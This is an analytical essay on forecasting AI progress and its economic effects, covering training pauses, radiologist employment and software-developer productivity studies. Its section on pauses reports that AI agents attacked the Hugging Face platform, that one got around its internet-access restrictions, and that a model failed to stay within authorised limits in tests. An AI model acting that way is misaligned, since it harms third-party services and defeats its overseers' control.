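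AI might also improve quickly at narrow tasks such as optimising code but more slowly at work that is harder to check. METR's note *Economics of recursive self improvement* (2026) concludes that none of the evidence for such bottlenecks is overwhelming and that a long, rapid acceleration remains possible. In August 2025, experts gave a median 20% chance that effective compute would be growing three times as fast by 2029, while superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting tournaments, gave 8%.

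Whitfill worked on both this model and the earlier forecast of slower compute, which leaves out feedback from AI research. The delays that forecast predicts apply only if this feedback stays too weak to offset a slowdown in compute.

### Pauses and withheld releases

Several slowdowns in 2026 were deliberate rather than caused by shortages. In August, after its agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some reinforcement learning for its latest models. According to its *Path to Astra* (2026), its largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August. Anthropic also paused some higher-risk training for several weeks. In September, another OpenAI agent got around restrictions on its internet access, and the Press Trust of India reported that the company would pause the remaining training and tool use of its most capable models. Reuters then reported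 that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in tests. In late September, the Associated Press reported that OpenAI had said it would resume training only when it was confident in additional safeguards.

A pause need not change the long-run rate of progress. If the time horizon doubles every four months, a complete two-week stop leaves it about 8% lower than it would have been, too little to see on METR's graph. A six-month stop would leave it at about a third of its expected level. If growth then returned to its old rate, the new trend line would run parallel to the old one. In the random-walk model, this is a single shock rather than a trend break. The loss could be smaller, because staff can keep working on algorithms and data centres while training is paused.

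If a company withholds a model, graphs that use release dates will show slower progress even though the company already has a more capable system. A forecaster could mistake this for a slowdown in the technology.

A trend line fitted to earlier data could not have anticipated these decisions. The systems' growing capability helped cause the alarm, so the trend changed the conditions it depended on, much as Lucas warned about economic policy. Cunningham and colleagues point out that the Trump administration, after an earlier hands-off stance, reacted to Anthropic's Mythos model with policies of its own. They add that even small delays in releasing models would reduce revenue, leaving less money for more compute. Repeated delays could therefore lower the growth rate itself.

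## Can a trend in AI capabilities forecast AI's effects?

A trend in AI capabilities can show which effects are becoming possible, but it is a poor guide to their size or timing. A better AI system changes employment only after firms adopt it, reorganise their work around it and find buyers for what they produce. In software, where AI is most advanced, developers who adopted AI tools wrote many times more code but released only about 30% more software.

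### From capability to employment

The table sets out the links between a capable system and a change in the number of jobs.

| Link | What has to happen |
|---|---|
| Reliability | The system works outside the test, often enough for the purpose |
| Cost | Using the system and checking its work costs less than the alternative |
| Adoption | Workers and firms start using it, and laws and insurers allow them to |
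| Reorganisation | Firms change the work that comes before and after it |
| Output | Firms produce more of something that people want |
| Employment | Firms need fewer people, or more |

Steady progress in AI capabilities can have sudden effects. Suppose an AI system does a job with twenty steps, and one mistake spoils the result. If the chance of a mistake at each step starts at 20% and halves every year, the chance of a flawless result is 1% at first, then 12%, 36%, 60% and 78%. A firm that needs a flawless result at least three times out of four has no use for the system for the first four years, even though the error rate falls at the same pace throughout. The firm may then need several more years to retrain its staff and change its procedures.

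### Hinton and the radiologists

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who later won a Nobel Prize, told a conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists. The New Republic quotes him as saying it was "completely obvious" that deep learning, the method behind modern AI, would outperform radiologists within five years, though he added that it might take ten. The economist Joshua Gans, who was there, recalls that nobody on stage objected. Gans distinguishes Hinton's prediction about what computers would do from his advice to stop training radiologists.

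The prediction was fairly accurate about benchmark performance. *AI isn't replacing radiologists*, in Works in Progress, reports that a 2017 model detected pneumonia on chest X-rays more accurately than a panel of radiologists, and that later models beat radiologists in tests covering hundreds of diseases. Radiology also accounts for 1,041 of the 1,357 AI medical devices approved in the United States (Eadicicco 2026, *This job has become the ultimate case study*).

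The number of American radiologists rose anyway, though estimates of the increase differ. AuntMinnie's *Radiologist pipeline trails increase in training positions* describes a study that found 34,328 in 2010 and 38,306 in 2022, an increase slightly faster than population growth. AJMC reported a count based on insurance claims that rose from 34,231 in 2016 to 44,524 in 2023. In *A decade after the 'Godfather of AI' said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), the economist Christoph Herpfer puts the growth over the past ten years at about 10%. Radiologists' average pay reached $571,000 in 2025.

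Several things limited the effect of AI's ability to read medical scans. Works in Progress reports that a model's accuracy can fall by as much as 20 percentage points on scans from other hospitals. The public insurance programmes Medicare and Medicaid pay for a scan only if a licensed physician does the final reading, and many malpractice insurers won't cover diagnoses that software makes alone.

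Even wide adoption did not guarantee a benefit. In 1998 American regulators approved software that marks suspicious areas on mammograms, and by 2010 clinicians used it on about 74% of mammograms. But researchers who studied 43 clinics found that those using the software performed 20% more biopsies without detecting more cancer. In 2018 Medicare stopped paying extra for its use.

Reading scans is also only part of a radiologist's job. A 2012 study of three hospitals found that it took 36% of radiologists' time. If AI had read every scan instantly, each radiologist could have handled at most about 1.6 times (1/0.64) as much work. The average includes teaching and hands-on procedures that many radiologists don't do, so the gain could be larger for someone who mostly reads scans.

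Higher productivity reduces employment only if demand grows more slowly:

workers needed = work demanded / work done per person

If each radiologist reads 25% more scans and doctors order 25% more, hospitals need as many radiologists as before. Something similar happened when hospitals replaced film with digital images in the early 2000s. At Vancouver General Hospital, radiologists' productivity rose by 27% for plain X-rays and 98% for CT scans within a year, and no radiologists lost their jobs. In the United States, the amount of imaging per insured patient grew by 60% between 2000 and 2008.

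Hinton now gives similar reasons for his mistake. In a June 2026 interview quoted in Townhall's *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong About What AI Would Do* (2026), he says that cheaper readings led to more scans. He says he also based his idea of the profession on a former student who disliked people and had found a job that involved only interpreting scans.

Researchers still disagree about how much of radiologists' continued employment comes from cheaper scans. A 2026 article in *JAMA Health Forum* claimed that imaging use had declined, which had let the country manage without more radiologists. The Neiman Health Policy Institute's *New Commentary Challenges Outdated Claims About Imaging Use and the Radiologist Workforce* (2026) replies that this claim rests on data ending in 2016 and that CT and MRI use has grown substantially since. An ageing population would have needed more scans even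 without AI.

Someone who in 2016 had extrapolated the trend in the number of radiologists would have forecast their employment better than Hinton did. But this is only one example, and people retell it because his forecast was wrong. It also covers a period in which AI could not do a radiologist's whole job.

### More code, slightly more software

The chain is easier to see in software because websites such as GitHub, where developers store and share code, record each stage of the work. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 GitHub developers between 2022 and 2026 in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with one who was similarly active in the same week a year earlier, then compared how their output changed.

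The table shows the combined effect of three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone. A commit is a saved set of changes. A pull request is a proposal to add changes to a project, and other people usually review it.

| Stage | Output compared with no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3× |
| Files changed | 3.9× |
| Commits | 2.8× |
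| Pull requests | 2.5× |
| Projects worked on | 1.5× |
| Releases | 1.3× |

Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gains with a model in which each stage combines the output of the previous stage with human effort. People still have to review code and decide what to release, so extra code soon stops helping. If human effort stays constant and the previous stage's output is x times its old level, the values they estimate give approximately

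next stage's output = (0.75 · x^(−3) + 0.25)^(−1/3)

Autocomplete is a good test because it helps only with writing code. It raised lines of code to 3.3 times their previous level. Applying the formula to that number five times gives the last column below.

| Stage | Measured gain from autocomplete | Gain from the formula |
|---|---|---|
| Files changed | 51% | 54% |
| Commits | 36% | 30% |
| Pull requests | 11% | 19% |
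| Projects worked on | 14% | 13% |
| Releases | 10% | 9% |

Demirer and colleagues chose the two values in the formula to match these measurements, so the fit is less impressive than it looks. But the formula implies that releases would rise by only about 9% even if autocomplete produced unlimited code. A forecaster could therefore extrapolate the amount of code perfectly and learn almost nothing about releases.

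Newer tools increased software releases more because they also help with later stages of development. Agents that work alongside the developer raised releases by 20%, twice as much as autocomplete. Demirer and colleagues therefore expect the gap between code and finished software to narrow as AI takes over more of the process.

Producing more software also doesn't guarantee that anyone uses it. The number of new iPhone apps rose from 30,000 to 50,000 a month before mid-2025 to about 100,000 in April 2026, but total use of each month's new apps in their first three months did not increase. These data leave out much of the software that businesses use, including what they write themselves, and the benefits there could be larger.

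*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses records from January 2024 to April 2026 for 802 developers at a mid-sized company that sells software to other businesses. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many.

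Only part of that increase came from AI. He and colleagues compared developers with their coworkers in the same month and estimated that AI had raised output to about 1.46 times its earlier level. The exact effect is uncertain because the developers chose when to start using the tools and how much to use them. The firm also paid for unlimited use, so its results are closer to an upper bound than to an average.

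Developers' output rose by about 12% when they started using AI and continued to grow with use, but doubled only after about nine months. Three important models came out during the study. Even with detailed records from inside a company, the researchers could not tell whether these advances in AI capability raised output, because use was rising at the same time. When they tested a false release date, in a month with no new model, it appeared to have as large an effect as the real ones.

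Meanwhile, the number of pull requests per reviewer doubled. The share that received any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. Developers did not later reverse a larger share of changes, which is some evidence that quality did not fall, but many kinds of defect don't lead to a reversal.

### Adoption, spending and jobs

AI companies' revenue has grown far faster than the number of firms using AI. The Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis reported in August 2026 that the share of firms using AI, as measured by a US Census Bureau survey, had risen from 18% to 22% in eight months. Sherwood News reported that OpenAI's annualised revenue rose from $6 billion in 2024 to over $20 billion in 2025. In September 2026 Axios, citing unnamed sources, put it near $70 billion. Revenue that triples every year doubles in about eight months,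 whereas the share of firms using AI grew by about a fifth over eight months.

Both trends can be accurate because existing customers can spend more. At the firm that He and colleagues studied, monthly spending on one coding tool rose from $42 to $856 per developer in nine months, partly because the tool replaced another one. Pull requests per developer rose only about 1.7-fold over the same period. Revenue is evidence that customers find AI valuable, but it can grow much faster than what they produce with it.

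Purchases of other software show little sign of disruption so far. Malo and colleagues found that packaged software rose from 46.3% of American software investment in 2022 to 49.6% in 2025, even though firms can now build more of their own. But in a 2026 McKinsey survey, 32% of respondents said their organisation had decided against at least one software purchase because it could build the software with coding agents. Such decisions may take time to appear in national figures or involve too little money to change them.

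Evidence on employment is mixed too. In an August 2026 update to the Stanford study known as "Canaries", Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers, but found no widespread displacement. Wu found no spike in unemployment among graduates as a whole. The two findings are compatible, since the most exposed jobs employ only some graduates, and people who can't get those jobs may find other work or continue studying. AI also may not have caused the whole gap between the groups of jobs.

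### Slow diffusion or a late surge

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI's effects will depend on how quickly it spreads through the economy. They expect large effects to take decades because people and institutions change slowly, especially where mistakes are dangerous. Their main precedent is electricity, which brought factories little benefit until owners redesigned buildings and production around electric motors.

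Others expect AI's effects to stay small while it can do only part of a job, then grow quickly once it can do the rest. If AI does a share s of a job instantly and a person does the rest, the person can complete 1/(1 − s) times as much work.

| Share of the job AI does | Work completed per person |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1× |
| 50% | 2× |
| 80% | 5× |
| 90% | 10× |
| 100% | No person needed |

If the share rose by ten percentage points a year, output per person would take five years to double. It would then grow fivefold over the next four years, and a year later the firm would need no workers. Extrapolating from the first five years would badly underestimate the later growth. Herpfer finds radiology reassuring because a job survives until AI can do all of its tasks, but the same reasoning implies that this protection could end abruptly.

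Erdil makes a related objection to the economist Daron Acemoglu's estimate that AI would raise economic output by about 0.7% over ten years. In Erdil's summary, AI could affect about 20% of tasks, and automation would be worth its cost for 23% of those, or 4.6% of all tasks. These tasks would become about 15% cheaper, which would raise productivity on them by about 18% (1/0.85 − 1). Multiplying 4.6% by 18% gives about 0.8%, close to Acemoglu's figure.

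Erdil considers this reasonable for a slightly better version of existing AI, but thinks most future gains will come from tasks AI cannot yet do. If AI could affect 80% of tasks and automation were worthwhile for 80% of those, the same calculation would give about 11%. Acemoglu's method therefore depends heavily on how long today's limits last, which is the hardest part to forecast.

Small effects today fit both views. To tell them apart, researchers would need an occupation in which AI can do every task reliably in ordinary workplaces, at a lower cost than people, and no law requires a human. Narayanan and Kapoor's view implies that firms would still take many years to change, while the other view implies a rapid fall in human work. Researchers should measure hours of human work per unit of output, because rising demand could keep the number of jobs steady even while AI took over most of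 the work.

A few cases show that AI can change an activity quickly when the people or companies adopting it don't need anyone else's agreement. New questions on Stack Overflow, a website where programmers help each other, fell to 986 in September 2026, 99.1% below the 2022 level according to Malo and colleagues. Any programmer could switch to a chatbot without asking an employer or regulator, though the decline began before ChatGPT was released. Works in Progress reports that machines already make 94% of moderation decisions at Facebook and 98% at Instagram, where one company controls the whole process.

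Radiologists and many other professionals work under far more outside constraints, and for them the slow-diffusion view has the better record so far. That record cannot refute the prediction of a late surge, because AI has not yet met the condition the surge depends on.

### Harms too rare to form a trend

Some possible effects of AI, such as a major cyberattack or a disaster involving a biological weapon, are too rare for forecasters to have a trend to extend. Several years without such an event are only weak evidence that the risk is low. If a harm occurs at random at a constant average rate of r times a year, the chance of ten years without one is e^(−10r). That chance is still about 5% when r is 0.3, which is nearly one event every three years.

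For AI, a record of years without a particular harm is even less informative, because the chance of that harm isn't constant. Years when no system could have caused it are no evidence of how likely it is once a system can.

A capability trend can help estimate when a harm becomes possible. When it happens then depends on whether someone attempts it, or an AI system does so unprompted, and on whether the defences hold. If the harm has a 5% chance of happening each year from then on, there is a 10% chance that it happens within about two years and a 10% chance that it still hasn't happened after 46. Even a forecaster who knew exactly when the harm became possible, and the exact yearly risk, could not say when it would happen.

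For example, trends in AI systems' hacking skills could have shown that an attack like the one on Hugging Face in July 2026 was becoming possible, but its timing depended on a particular test that OpenAI was running. Near misses are more common than disasters, so there may eventually be enough of them to show a trend. That trend could be used to forecast disasters only if the proportion of near misses that turn into disasters stayed fairly stable, which is doubtful while both the systems and the defences are changing.
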